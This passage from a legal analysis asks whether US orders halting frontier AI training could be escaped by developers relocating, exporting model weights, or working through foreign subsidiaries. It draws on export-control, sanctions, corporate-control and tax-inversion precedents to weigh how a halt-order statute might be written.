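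The most important objection is that using a model is not the same as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau followed its 2009 opinion on remote computing with two more, in 2011 and 2014, and that companies have relied on all three. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

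The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can sometimes recover ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States still excludes finished programs. This is a strong argument about the text of the regulations, but it is less convincing about the risk because distillation can be automated on a large scale.

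Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later, so the court may never have to decide the question.

These objections concern customers who use a model remotely. They are much less useful to a company that wants to take the model abroad, because the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

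### Austria's letter and what a move could have changed

Austria sent a letter asking the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic. The letter did not offer data centres, electricity or visas, and Anthropic did not move. But the suggestion raises the question of whether moving to Vienna would have freed the company from the American order.

If Anthropic had tried to leave after 12 June, its executives could have flown to Vienna, but they could not lawfully have taken the two models with them. Sending weights to a server in Austria is an export, and the letter required a licence for every destination, even if Anthropic owned the server and only its American employees used it.

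Suppose instead that Anthropic had moved a year earlier and later received permission to bring the weights over. US export rules cover American-origin items wherever they are. Sending the weights on from Austria to France would be a "reexport", and giving them to another company in Vienna would be an "in-country transfer". Lutnick's letter covered both. A new charter, headquarters or owner does not change where a company trained a model, so such controls can still apply after the company has completely changed its nationality.

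However, an item can be subject to US export rules without needing a licence, and the bureau no longer has a general licensing category for advanced model weights. A developer that sends its weights abroad before it receives an order may therefore have broken no export rule, unless the destination or the recipient is restricted for some other reason. The government could still restrict later transfers, but it would have lost its best chance to stop the weights from leaving the country.

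The American claim also weakens as more of the work takes place abroad. US rules can cover a foreign-made item if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value for most destinations, or 10% for some. Nobody has settled how to measure that share for a neural network.

| What the company has in Vienna | Connection to the United States | Strength of the American claim under export law |
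|---|---|---|
| Weights trained in San Francisco | American origin | Strong for copies of the weights, disputed for customers who only use the model |
| A San Francisco model that the Vienna team has trained further | The original weights | Uncertain, because it depends on how officials value the American part |
| A new model trained in Vienna with code from San Francisco | The code, and perhaps the chips | Stronger for the code than for the new weights |
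| A new model with European code and no American chips | None, unless Americans help | Little or none |

Some other governments don't accept that controls can follow technology across borders. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that "goods and technology do not have any nationality", and the administration lifted the controls later that year. European companies now comply with many American reexport rules, partly because they need American supplies. A similar need gives Washington influence over a developer that still buys American chips, but it doesn't oblige an Austrian court to enforce an American order.

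The US government would also find it harder than China's to keep people in the country. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed the government to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. Judges can also take the passports of people awaiting trial. But the government has no general power to stop engineers from leaving just because their knowledge is valuable. Some of what they know may be controlled technology, which they would need a licence to share with foreign colleagues. The June letter covered only the two models, so it would not have stopped the engineers from starting again with a new one.

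### OpenAI's commitment to California

A government can also ask a developer to promise not to leave. In October 2025 OpenAI had to settle its restructuring plan with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, because a non-profit controlled the company. When the review ended, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reported that OpenAI had made several concessions, including a commitment to remain in California.

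Bonta's statement did not explain what "remain" meant or how long the commitment would last. The word can hardly refer to incorporation, since OpenAI is a Delaware company. It might mean keeping the headquarters, most of the staff, or only a substantial office in California. If OpenAI moved its chief executive and 50 senior researchers to London but kept 3,000 people in San Francisco, OpenAI and Bonta could disagree about whether it had remained, and each could claim to be right.

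How California can enforce the promise depends on its legal form. If it is a term of a binding agreement, Bonta or a successor could ask a court to order OpenAI to keep it. Damages would be a poor substitute, because it is hard to put a price on the loss of a headquarters. If it is only an assurance that OpenAI gave during negotiations, California would have to rely on political pressure and on its powers over charitable assets, which matter because a non-profit foundation can still appoint OpenAI's directors. In either case, the federal government could not sue to enforce the promise, because OpenAI made it to California.

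The promise is also poorly suited to preventing OpenAI from escaping a halt order. Moving to Texas would break it, even though OpenAI would remain as American and exposed to a federal order as before. Converting into a Cayman company might not break it if everyone stayed in San Francisco. The promise also would not clearly stop OpenAI from training a model in a foreign data centre.

A promise meant to deter a developer from moving abroad to escape a halt order would cover its charter, where its senior managers work and where the weights are stored. It would also require the developer to give notice, for example 90 days, before changing any of these. The notice period might be the most useful part, because the government could ask a court for an injunction while the people and servers were still within the court's jurisdiction. The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel is stronger because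 it gives the government a veto rather than just notice.

### The example developer in Singapore

Suppose the board and 20 senior executives of the example developer have moved to Singapore by 15 April, six weeks after the halt order. The company is still a Delaware corporation, 1,000 researchers still work in San Francisco, and Americans still own 62% of the shares.

Of the three tests, only the real-seat test now points to Singapore. The 1 March order still binds the developer, and its Delaware charter remains a basis for new US orders about its conduct abroad.

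Enforcing the order against the executives is harder. US courts can subpoena American citizens and residents who live abroad, as they did with Blackmer, but they cannot subpoena a Singaporean executive in Singapore. Extradition normally requires conduct that is a crime in both countries, and ignoring an American halt order would probably not be a crime under Singapore law. The executives might be safe as long as they never visited the United States, which would be a serious restriction for people who run an American company.

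Where the researchers are matters more than where the executives are. The government needs to rely on the developer's nationality only when both the researchers and the servers are abroad. Each row of the table includes the moves in the rows above it.

| What the developer has moved | Grounds for an American order | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Board and executives | Territory and nationality | Staff, servers and money in the United States |
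| Researchers and the training run | Nationality | Remaining American property, and penalties for staff who return |
| Weights trained in San Francisco | Nationality, and American origin if the government requires a licence | The same, plus penalties for any unlicensed export |
| The charter, to the Cayman Islands | American origin of the model, and American ownership if a statute uses it, both open to dispute | Whatever property, customers and suppliers the developer still has in the United States |

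Moving its headquarters abroad makes the developer less American under the chip rules, but not under a letter like the one to Anthropic. As the Harvard essay explains, the definition of "foreign person" that Lutnick's letter used covers companies not incorporated in the United States. The developer has a Delaware charter, so it is not a foreign person even when its managers are in Singapore. Its London subsidiary is one, and so are its Singaporean employees unless they are also US citizens or lawful residents. The developer would need a licence to share the restricted model with any of them. It would also need one to send the model to its American executives in Singapore, because the letter covered every destination.

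If the developer then became a Cayman company, it would be a foreign person. It is unclear whether it would need a licence to keep a restricted model it already had, since a conversion transfers nothing to anyone. But an American partner would need a licence to give it another restricted model, even if the transfer took place in San Francisco. A developer that still depends on American technology could therefore be worse off under export law if it gave up its American charter.

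A developer could escape most easily if the halt order forbade training but did not mention the weights. The developer could stop the run in Oregon on 1 March, as ordered, and send the half-trained model to Singapore the next day. The shipment would be lawful unless another export rule required a licence. The order would still forbid the developer to resume the run in Singapore, but officials would have to enforce it against a model they could no longer seize. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid the transfer of the weights in the same order, before the developer had time to copy them.

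## Placing the work in a foreign subsidiary or spin-off

An American developer can keep its charter, managers and shareholders and have a foreign company do the forbidden work. The US government can then order the foreign company to stop, which usually means regulating a national of another state, or order the developer to use its control over the foreign company to stop the work. The second order has a better legal basis, but it works only while the developer still has that control and the foreign company's managers obey.

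### Subsidiary, spin-off and sale

The example developer owns all the shares in its London subsidiary. Under English law, shareholders can remove a company's directors by a simple majority of the votes. Under the standard constitution that many private companies use, shareholders with 75% of the votes can also instruct the directors to act or not to act. The developer can therefore stop a training run in London, and if the US government ordered it to, the American company would only have to use rights it already has.

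In a spin-off, a parent gives its shares in a subsidiary to its own shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. Delaware law usually treats this as a dividend, which the board can declare without a shareholder vote if the company has enough surplus assets. After a spin-off, Americans would own 62% of both companies. But the developer could no longer replace the London directors, and there might be no single American shareholder that the US government could order to replace them.

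In a sale, outsiders buy the shares from the developer, along with the votes that come with them. A foreign buyer may be beyond the reach of American courts.

| Structure | Who can replace the London directors | Most useful target for an American order |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | The developer | The developer |
| Spin-off | The developer's shareholders, voting together | The developer, for anything it still supplies to London |
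| Sale of all the shares | The buyer | The buyer, if American courts have jurisdiction over it |

A spun-off company often depends on its former parent for a year or more. The London company might still license software from the developer in San Francisco, borrow its engineers and use its cloud account. The United States can order the developer to stop providing this support, even though the developer no longer owns shares in the London company.

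The London company also needs the model's weights, and if the halt order also forbids transferring them, the developer cannot lawfully supply them after 1 March. The United States would have a much harder time stopping a project that the London company started by itself before that date. In most of the older disputes over subsidiaries, the foreign company had likewise already started, with a contract and a factory in place when the US government objected.

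### Fruehauf

In 1957, American officials stopped Ford's Canadian subsidiary from selling 1,000 trucks to China through an order to its parent company in the United States. David Small, the State Department lawyer responsible for such disputes from 1983 to 1987, mentions the case in a history of them in *Managing Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Problems* (1988).

US officials tried the same method in France in 1964, and it failed. Fruehauf-France, a majority American-owned trailer manufacturer, had agreed to supply the French truck maker Berliet with semi-trailers for export to China. After the officials began investigating the sale, Fruehauf-France's American parent told it to cancel. Berliet refused to release it from the contract and threatened to sue.

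Raoul Massardy, the company's president, resigned, and the minority French directors sued the American directors and shareholders. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, the commercial court found that Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, that cancelling the contract would expose the company to more than five million francs in damages, and that more than 600 French employees would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. The court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract.

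The Paris Court of Appeal upheld this on 22 May 1965. It reasoned that judges should put the company's interests ahead of the personal interests of particular shareholders, even majority shareholders. The US Treasury then accepted that the Americans no longer controlled Fruehauf-France and dropped the matter.

The French courts suspended the parent's control of Fruehauf-France, so the parent could no longer carry out Washington's order. The courts did not need to decide whether the subsidiary was American, but they could suspend the parent's control only because French insiders were willing to sue. The example developer's London subsidiary has no minority shareholders, and the developer can remove its directors at will, so resistance to an American order would probably have to come from the British government.

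### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981, after the Polish government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned exports of American equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European manufacturers needed American rotors for the pipeline's compressor turbines. Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, explains that the ban was easy to get around because General Electric had already delivered some rotors to Britain and Italy, and a French company had a licence to make more.

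On 18 June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The extension applied even to contracts signed before the first ban. The US Commerce Department estimated that it affected about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries.

One of the subsidiaries was Dresser (France), which had agreed to supply 21 compressors. Dresser Industries, a Delaware corporation based in Dallas, owned nearly all of the subsidiary through a Liechtenstein company. On 23 August the French government formally ordered Dresser (France) to complete the contract. Three days later, French police watched as workers loaded the first three compressors onto a Soviet ship.

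Appleton (1984) recounts in *Dresser Industries* that the Commerce Department moved to cut Dresser (France) off from all American exports about two hours after the ship sailed. Twelve days later it narrowed the penalty to oil and gas technology. It also penalized companies in Britain, Italy and West Germany. The US commerce secretary estimated that four of the European companies would each lose between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years, and that American companies would lose about $600 million.

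Dresser asked a US court to lift the penalty. It argued that Dresser (France) was a French company and that its employees faced punishment in France if they disobeyed the French order. The government answered that actual control mattered more than legal form. It pointed out that the head of Dresser's compressor group, which included the French company, had the authority to make Dresser (France) obey the American ban but chose not to. It also accused Dresser of encouraging France to issue its order. The judge refused to lift the penalty but did not decide whether the United States had jurisdiction over the French company.

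The government's argument about the compressor group would be more useful in a halt-order case than its argument about French nationality, because it rests on there being a person in an American group who could have stopped the work. The French order complicates this argument, because an executive who obeyed Washington would have told people in France to break French law.

Small is doubtful that any of the pipeline cases was purely about ownership, because American goods or technology were probably involved in each. Dresser (France) had used technology licensed from its parent since 1976. The London subsidiary would be in a similar position if it trained a model designed in San Francisco, but not if it had designed its own.

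### The Sensor judgment

A Dutch court ruled directly on a company's nationality. Sensor Nederland was a Dutch company owned, through another Dutch company, by Geosource of Houston. In 1982 it agreed to supply the French company Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles with geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. After Reagan extended the ban, Sensor said it had to obey because it was American-owned. The French buyer sued Sensor in The Hague.

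Dutch law governed the contract, so the American ban could excuse Sensor only if the court was willing to give effect to a foreign rule. The judge first asked whether international law allowed the United States to make such a rule for a company in the Netherlands. *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), the published report of the judgment, lists the three possible grounds that the court considered:

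- **Nationality.** The judge found that Sensor was Dutch, because it existed under Dutch law and had its office and management in the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries provided that each would treat companies formed under the other's law as companies of that other country. The United States had therefore agreed to treat a company like Sensor as Dutch.
- **Protection of the state.** A state may sometimes regulate foreigners abroad to protect its security or its creditworthiness. The judge held that American foreign policy towards the Soviet Union did not qualify.
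- **Effects.** The judge found that sending non-American goods from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect within the United States.

On 17 September 1982, the judge ordered Sensor to deliver.

The treaty argument was strong because the Supreme Court had recently read a similar clause the same way. In *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano*, decided three days before Reagan extended the ban, a New York company with a Japanese parent claimed a treaty right to favour Japanese executives. The Court held that the company was American because it existed under New York law, so it had to obey American employment law. By the same reasoning, a Dutch company with a Texan parent would seem to be Dutch.

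A British court hearing a case about the London subsidiary would have no equivalent modern treaty to rely on, but it would probably still treat the company as British. The other two grounds would be stronger for the United States than they were in *Sensor*. A model that could help someone attack American power stations threatens national security much more directly than a shipment of geophones, and the harm could occur in the United States. The US government would still need evidence that the particular model posed such a threat.

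*Sensor* is also a modest precedent, because it was an urgent ruling by a trial court and binds nobody outside the Netherlands. It matters because it so clearly rejected the idea that a parent company's nationality passes to its subsidiary.

### Washington's retreat

Reagan lifted the pipeline restrictions on 13 November 1982, announcing a "substantial agreement" with Western Europe on trade with the Soviet bloc. About three hours later, as Perlow describes, the French foreign ministry said France was not a party to it. France wanted the restrictions to look like an illegal measure that Washington had abandoned, while Reagan needed to show he had got something in return for lifting them.

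The retreat ended the lawsuits before a court could rule on Dresser's main argument. Perlow had little doubt that the restrictions violated international law when applied to companies in Europe. But the US government never conceded this, and Small notes that Congress kept the power to regulate foreign subsidiaries when it renewed the export statute in 1985. *Sensor* increased the pressure on Washington, though the harm to diplomatic relations seems to have mattered more. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls, also concludes that imposing American rules on allied countries led to political crises.

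Allied governments now resist less often. *Allies As Collateral*, an article in the Fordham International Law Journal, attributes this to their dependence on the dollar and on American-controlled data and cloud services. The ruling in *Sensor* may therefore do little to protect a subsidiary that relies on American chips or cloud services.

### Section 414

The Third Restatement's drafters faced the same problem. According to Perlow and Appleton, the 1981 draft would have allowed the United States to regulate foreign companies that Americans substantially owned or controlled, as long as the regulation was reasonable. Section 414 of the final text instead starts with a general rule against regulating foreign companies because of their owners' nationality.

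Section 414 then allows two exceptions. A state may give a parent instructions about matters such as group accounts, disclosure to investors and tax returns. In exceptional cases it may also regulate what the foreign subsidiary does, through an order to either company. Three factors are especially relevant:

1. whether the regulation is essential to a programme that serves a major national interest;
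2. whether the programme can work only if it covers foreign subsidiaries;
3. whether the regulation conflicts, or is likely to conflict, with the law or policy of the subsidiary's own state.

It is harder to justify an order to the subsidiary than an order to the parent.

The pipeline ban did badly on these factors, because the equipment was available elsewhere and France had ordered its companies to deliver it. A halt order could do better, because preventing a catastrophe is a major national interest and an order that covers only San Francisco is useless if the same team can finish the run in London. The first two factors would support the order less if unrelated companies could lawfully train equally dangerous models. If Britain had no objection to the order, the United States would have a good argument that the case is exceptional.

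Under section 403 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, when two states make reasonable but conflicting rules, one should defer if the other's interest is "clearly greater". Britain could argue that it has the greater interest because the engineers, servers and company are all in London. The United States could answer that an escaped model would not stay there. Under another section, a state generally may not order someone to break the law of the country where they are acting. A British order like the one France gave Dresser could therefore defeat the American order.

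The Fourth Restatement of 2018 no longer treats this balancing of interests as required by international law, but Section 414 is still a useful guide to which orders other governments are likely to accept.

### Binding the subsidiary: Cuba and Iran

American sanctions on Cuba apply directly to foreign subsidiaries, because the regulations cover any company that Americans own or control, wherever it is incorporated. From 1975 the Treasury often gave these subsidiaries permission to trade with Cuba, but Congress ended most of that in 1992. Canada responded by forbidding Canadian companies to comply with the American rules, so Canadian subsidiaries of American companies risked breaking one country's law by obeying the other's. In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves because of the American rules, then put them back after the Canadian government began looking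 into it.

Since 2012, US sanctions on Iran have barred any foreign company that an American owns or controls from knowingly doing business with Iran that would be illegal for the American. A company is owned or controlled if the American holds at least 50% of it by vote or value, holds a majority of the board seats, or otherwise directs its actions, policies or personnel decisions. If the subsidiary breaks the rule, the American parent pays the civil penalty, so officials can collect it without going abroad.

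The parent may be liable even if it tried to prevent the violation. Kollmorgen, an American engineering company, bought the Turkish company Elsim in 2013. Kollmorgen knew Elsim had Iranian customers, told Elsim's managers to stop serving them and trained the staff. Elsim kept sending engineers to Iran, and its managers had records falsified to hide the trips. Kollmorgen reported the violations after an employee complained through its ethics hotline. In 2019 it settled with the Treasury for only $13,381, largely because it had tried hard to prevent the violations. The Treasury also put the Turkish manager responsible on a sanctions list.

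A halt-order statute could copy the Iran rule and fine the developer for any forbidden training by a foreign company it controls. That would give the developer a strong reason to supervise its London subsidiary. But a large developer might find a fine cheaper than abandoning the model, so the statute would need a much heavier penalty than the one Kollmorgen paid.

### The duty of best efforts

European governments have traditionally objected to American rules for foreign subsidiaries, but some have given their own parent companies orders about subsidiaries abroad. Small describes Swedish and Danish laws of 1985 that barred companies from investing in apartheid South Africa and required parent companies to use their control over subsidiaries to prevent such investments. The Swedish government argued that it was only directing Swedish managers, and accepted that a state should not force its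 own companies to break the law of the country where they operate.

The European Union adopted a similar approach in its sanctions on Russia. Its regulations do not directly bind a company formed under Russian law merely because a European owns it. In June 2024 the EU began requiring the owner to make "best efforts" to ensure that the foreign companies it owns or controls do not undermine the sanctions. The regulation's explanatory recitals limit this duty to what is feasible given the owner's size and degree of effective control. They also make allowance for an owner that foreign law prevents from exercising control, as long as the owner did not cause the problem itself.

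European rules can affect a subsidiary even if they do not bind it directly. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court backs contract termination over Russian sanctions* describes how a Dutch-owned Russian company ended a dredging contract for a liquefied natural gas terminal in Russia. A Dutch court upheld the decision because the work would have breached EU sanctions.

A best-efforts duty is easier for a host state to accept than the Cuban model, because the London subsidiary would still be a British company taking instructions from its shareholder. But a developer that disliked the halt order might do the minimum. It could ask the subsidiary to stop, receive a refusal and tell the US government that it had tried. A good statute would list the steps the developer must take, such as replacing the subsidiary's directors, withdrawing its engineers and cutting off its access to computing.

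### Outbound investment and the 2025 statute

The US outbound investment rules are the closest existing model for AI, although they regulate investment rather than training. Since January 2025, Treasury regulations have barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. The AI ban covers companies developing systems that are trained with more than 10^25 computing operations or intended for certain military or surveillance uses. Americans must report some investments in companies with less powerful systems.

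An American parent must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop its controlled foreign entities from making an investment that would be illegal for the parent. A foreign company is generally a controlled foreign entity if the parent holds more than 50% of its voting interest or of its board's voting power. In judging whether a parent did enough, the Treasury considers agreements with the subsidiary, the parent's use of its shareholder rights, staff training, internal controls and audits.

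If the London subsidiary tried to buy a stake in a Shanghai AI company, the developer would have to use its votes and internal rules to prevent the purchase. The subsidiary would break no American rule by buying the stake, but the developer could face a penalty if it had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The regulations also forbid an American with authority at a foreign company to knowingly direct it to make a prohibited investment. An American chief executive in London could therefore be personally liable, even if the company had no American parent.

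Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence statute that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The Act extends the programme beyond China to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under the Maduro government, and adds hypersonic weapons technology and high-performance computing. The Treasury has 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue regulations under the Act. Until those take effect, the 2025 regulations still apply to parent companies.

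The definite threshold and the list of steps are the most useful features for a halt order. A developer can tell in advance whether it would be responsible for the London company. But it could also work out exactly how many shares to sell to avoid that responsibility.

### Nexperia

All of these models assume that a parent with enough votes can make a subsidiary obey. A dispute at Nexperia, a Dutch chip manufacturer, showed how that assumption can fail.

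Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen and makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive. In 2025 Nexperia produced most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging, mostly at its own factory in Dongguan. The United States had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended the list's export restrictions to companies that Wingtech owned, including Nexperia.

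The next day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods for the first time. His order left Nexperia's ownership unchanged but barred the company for a year from moving assets, technology or operations without his permission.

Wingtech kept ownership of Nexperia but lost control of it in a separate case in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Nexperia's European managers accused Zhang of a conflict of interest, saying among other things that he had made Nexperia order far more wafers than it needed from another company he owned. In early October the court suspended Zhang as a director, appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a custodian's management.

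On 4 October, China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting certain products. Later that month, the unit told its employees to follow its own managers and said they could refuse instructions from outside the Chinese company. The Dutch headquarters owned the unit and had the court's support, but it could not direct the Dongguan factory.

On 26 October headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the unit had not met its payment terms. The stoppage gave headquarters some leverage, but it also disrupted the supply of finished chips, and Honda had to stop production at a factory in Mexico. China began granting export exemptions in November, after talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The corporate conflict continued, and on 11 February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation into Nexperia's management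 and kept Zhang suspended.

*Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, argues that trading away restrictions such as the Affiliates Rule for economic concessions weakens the claim that the restrictions are necessary for security. A similar bargain over a halt order would damage the government's best argument for regulating a foreign subsidiary under section 414.

Local managers can defy a parent even without a government's open support. In 2020 the board of Arm China, a joint venture of the British chip designer Arm, voted seven to one to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu. Wu kept the company's official seal, which Chinese companies need to sign documents and change their registration, and stayed in charge until 2022.

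A London subsidiary would not necessarily defy its parent as Nexperia's Dongguan unit did. An English court would normally enforce a shareholder's decision to replace directors, and holding a company's seal does not give British managers control of it. The risk of defiance is greatest if the host state supports the local managers. A parent's power also depends heavily on what it supplies. Nexperia's headquarters could withhold the next shipment of wafers, but an AI subsidiary with a full copy of the weights and its own servers may not need anything more from its parent.

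### The London subsidiary at 100% and at 40%

Suppose the London subsidiary starts the forbidden run in April, using a copy of the model it has had since January, and the US government orders the developer to stop the run. As long as the developer owns all the subsidiary's shares, it can instruct the London directors and dismiss them if they refuse. The statutory dismissal procedure normally takes at least 28 days, but many subsidiaries' constitutions let a parent dismiss directors immediately by written notice. If the servers are on the developer's cloud account, its San Francisco office can stop the run within minutes.

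Under a 1980 statute, British ministers can forbid people doing business in the United Kingdom to comply with foreign measures that threaten British trading interests. They would have less reason to use this power over a dangerous training run than over a lost export order, and they might even ask the developer to stop the run.

In June the developer sells 60% of the London company to foreign investors and keeps 40%. The buyers now have enough votes to choose the directors. The developer can still block a change to the company's constitution, which needs 75% of the votes, but it can't order the company to stop training. The US government can make the developer withdraw its engineers and end its software licences. If the London company owns its copy of the weights and rents British servers, losing that support may only slow the training run.

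The result under each model depends partly on the terms of the sale. The buyers might agree to let the developer appoint three of the five directors, especially if they know little about AI.

| Model for a halt-order statute | Developer owns 100% | Developer owns 40% and appoints two of five directors | Developer owns 40% and appoints three of five directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba: bind the subsidiary | London must stop | London is free, unless the developer controls it in some other way | London must stop |
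| Iran: bind the subsidiary and fine the parent | London must stop, or the developer pays | London is free, unless the developer controls it in some other way | London must stop, or the developer pays |
| EU: best efforts by the parent | The developer must do everything feasible | Probably no duty | The developer must do what its board majority allows |
| Outbound investment: all reasonable steps by the parent | The developer must use its votes and internal controls | No duty | The developer must use its board majority |

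A 20% threshold like the one in the TikTok statute would cover London in every column, because the developer alone holds 40%. But it would not give the developer the votes to stop the run. If the statute also fined the developer for London's conduct, it would punish a minority shareholder for the majority's decision. Making the developer responsible for the sale itself would be fairer and more effective.

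The US government has the most influence before the sale in June. It could forbid the developer from selling shares in any company that has a copy of the model, or allow a sale only if the developer keeps a contractual right to stop large training runs. Britain can review and block purchases of sensitive businesses under its National Security and Investment Act, so the US government could also ask Britain to block the sale. If the two governments disagreed, the contractual right would hold only to the extent that a British court was allowed to enforce it.

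## Rules that disregard a change of nationality made to escape an obligation

A legislature can disregard certain changes of corporate nationality, even though companies that move abroad usually expect the authorities to accept their new nationality. Congress has done this for taxes and government contracts, and arbitrators have done something similar to companies that changed nationality to sue a state. Legislators could draw on both approaches when writing a halt-order statute.

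### The American tax rule against inversions

Around 2000, several American companies, including Tyco and Ingersoll-Rand, placed themselves under new foreign parent companies, often in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle, 2021) explains that these deals, known as inversions, saved tax but moved little or no real business. Congress responded in October 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code, *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*. The section applies to deals completed after 4 March 2003, more than a year and a half before it was enacted.

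Section 7874 applies when a foreign company acquires substantially all of an American company's property, directly or by acquiring the company itself, and two other conditions are met. The American company's former shareholders must own at least 60% of the foreign company after the acquisition, by votes or by value, because of the shares they held in the American company. The group must also lack substantial business activities in the foreign company's country, compared with its business worldwide.

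The tax treatment depends on how much of the foreign parent the old shareholders own, according to a 2018 Treasury notice reproduced by Tax Notes. At 80% or more, US tax law treats the parent as an American corporation, so the inversion brings no tax benefit. From 60% up to 80%, the parent counts as foreign, but for ten years the old American company cannot use losses or most tax credits to reduce its tax on gains from transferring assets to the foreign group or on income from licensing them. Below 60%, section 7874 does not apply.

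Suppose the example developer combines with a foreign AI company under a new Irish parent. None of the foreign company's shareholders are American, and the group does little business in Ireland. Americans hold 62% of the developer's shares before the deal. In three versions of the deal, the developer's old shareholders receive 85%, 70% or 55% of the new parent.

| Old shareholders' stake | Americans' stake | US tax treatment of the parent | Federal contracting ban | Majority-ownership test |
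|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 52.7% | American | Applies | American |
| 70% | 43.4% | Foreign, with ten years of extra tax rules for the developer | Does not apply | Not American |
| 55% | 34.1% | Foreign | Does not apply | Not American |

The tax thresholds measure how much of the company its earlier owners still hold after the merger, whatever their nationality. If Germans had owned the whole developer before the merger, the tax results would be the same. Section 7874 treats a company as American because it was American before and still has largely the same owners, so it is not a control test.

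A company can't get below the thresholds just by issuing new shares. Suppose the developer puts an empty Cayman parent above itself and, under the same plan, the parent sells enough shares to the public to reduce the old shareholders' stake to 55%. Section 7874 ignores the newly sold shares, so the old shareholders still count as holding 100%. It also ignores transfers of property if they are part of a plan with avoidance as a principal purpose. A foreign company that acquires the American company's property within a set four-year period counts as acting under a plan, so officials don't have to prove what the directors intended.

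The exception for substantial business activities covers companies with a real business in the new country. The Treasury once set the threshold at 10% of the group's activity, and several companies used the exception to move to Britain. It raised the threshold to 25% in 2012. Its final rule, published on GovInfo, requires the foreign country to have at least 25% each of the group's employees, assets and income. A developer with 40% of its staff and 30% of its assets in Ireland but only 10% of its income there would not qualify.

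Section 7874 treats a foreign parent as American only for federal tax. The Irish parent in the first row would pay tax like a Delaware corporation, but the section gives no official the power to stop it from training a model.

### The ban on government contracts

Since 2002, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on contracts with corporate expatriates* has barred the Department of Homeland Security from signing contracts with inverted companies and their subsidiaries. It uses the 80% threshold and has a similar exception for substantial business activities. It has no cut-off date, so it also covers companies that inverted long before Congress passed it.

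Congress extended the ban to the whole federal government in its 2008 spending legislation and has renewed it in later spending acts, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition*. The *American Business for American Companies Act of 2026*, a February 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, would make the ban permanent, according to a press release on the local news site RiverBender.

A contractor that inverts mid-contract must tell the government within five business days. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting with Inverted Domestic Corporations* (2015), the government may then be unable to pay for work done after the inversion. The ban exempts contracts that predate the legislation, and agencies can waive it in the interest of national security. A developer whose models the armed forces depended on would be a likely candidate for a waiver.

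A company that does not sell to the government loses nothing under the ban. But the ban requires the company itself to report an inversion by a short deadline, which would be useful in a halt order.

### Whether the rules reduced inversions

The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) identified 60 inversions from 1983 to 2015. The first was by McDermott, an engineering company that moved its tax residence to Panama but kept its headquarters in Houston. Inversions slowed in 2003, when companies expected Congress to pass a retroactive law, and stopped briefly after it did so in 2004. They resumed in 2005, with seven in 2012.

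The 2004 law mostly ended one kind of inversion, in which a company moved to a tax haven without changing anything else. Companies then inverted by merging with real foreign businesses or by using the exception for substantial activities. In the first nine months of 2014, ten companies with total assets of about $300 billion announced inversions. The Treasury tightened its rules that September, and only four of the ten deals went ahead. The rules were not the only reason. Pfizer's bid for the British drug company AstraZeneca failed because the two sides could not agree. Foreign companies bought three of the six companies that cancelled.

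Pfizer tried again with Allergan, an Irish company that had grown partly by buying American ones. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56% of the combined company, just under the 60% threshold. In April 2016 the Treasury issued a rule that disregarded the part of a foreign company's stock that came from buying American companies in the previous three years. By one estimate, this raised the Pfizer shareholders' stake to about 70%. Pfizer abandoned the merger two days later.

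That is strong evidence that the rules stopped at least one very large deal. The wider figures reported by Marples and Gravelle are consistent with this. Foreign acquisitions of American businesses fell by 15% in 2016 and 32% in 2017. Acquisitions from Ireland fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017.

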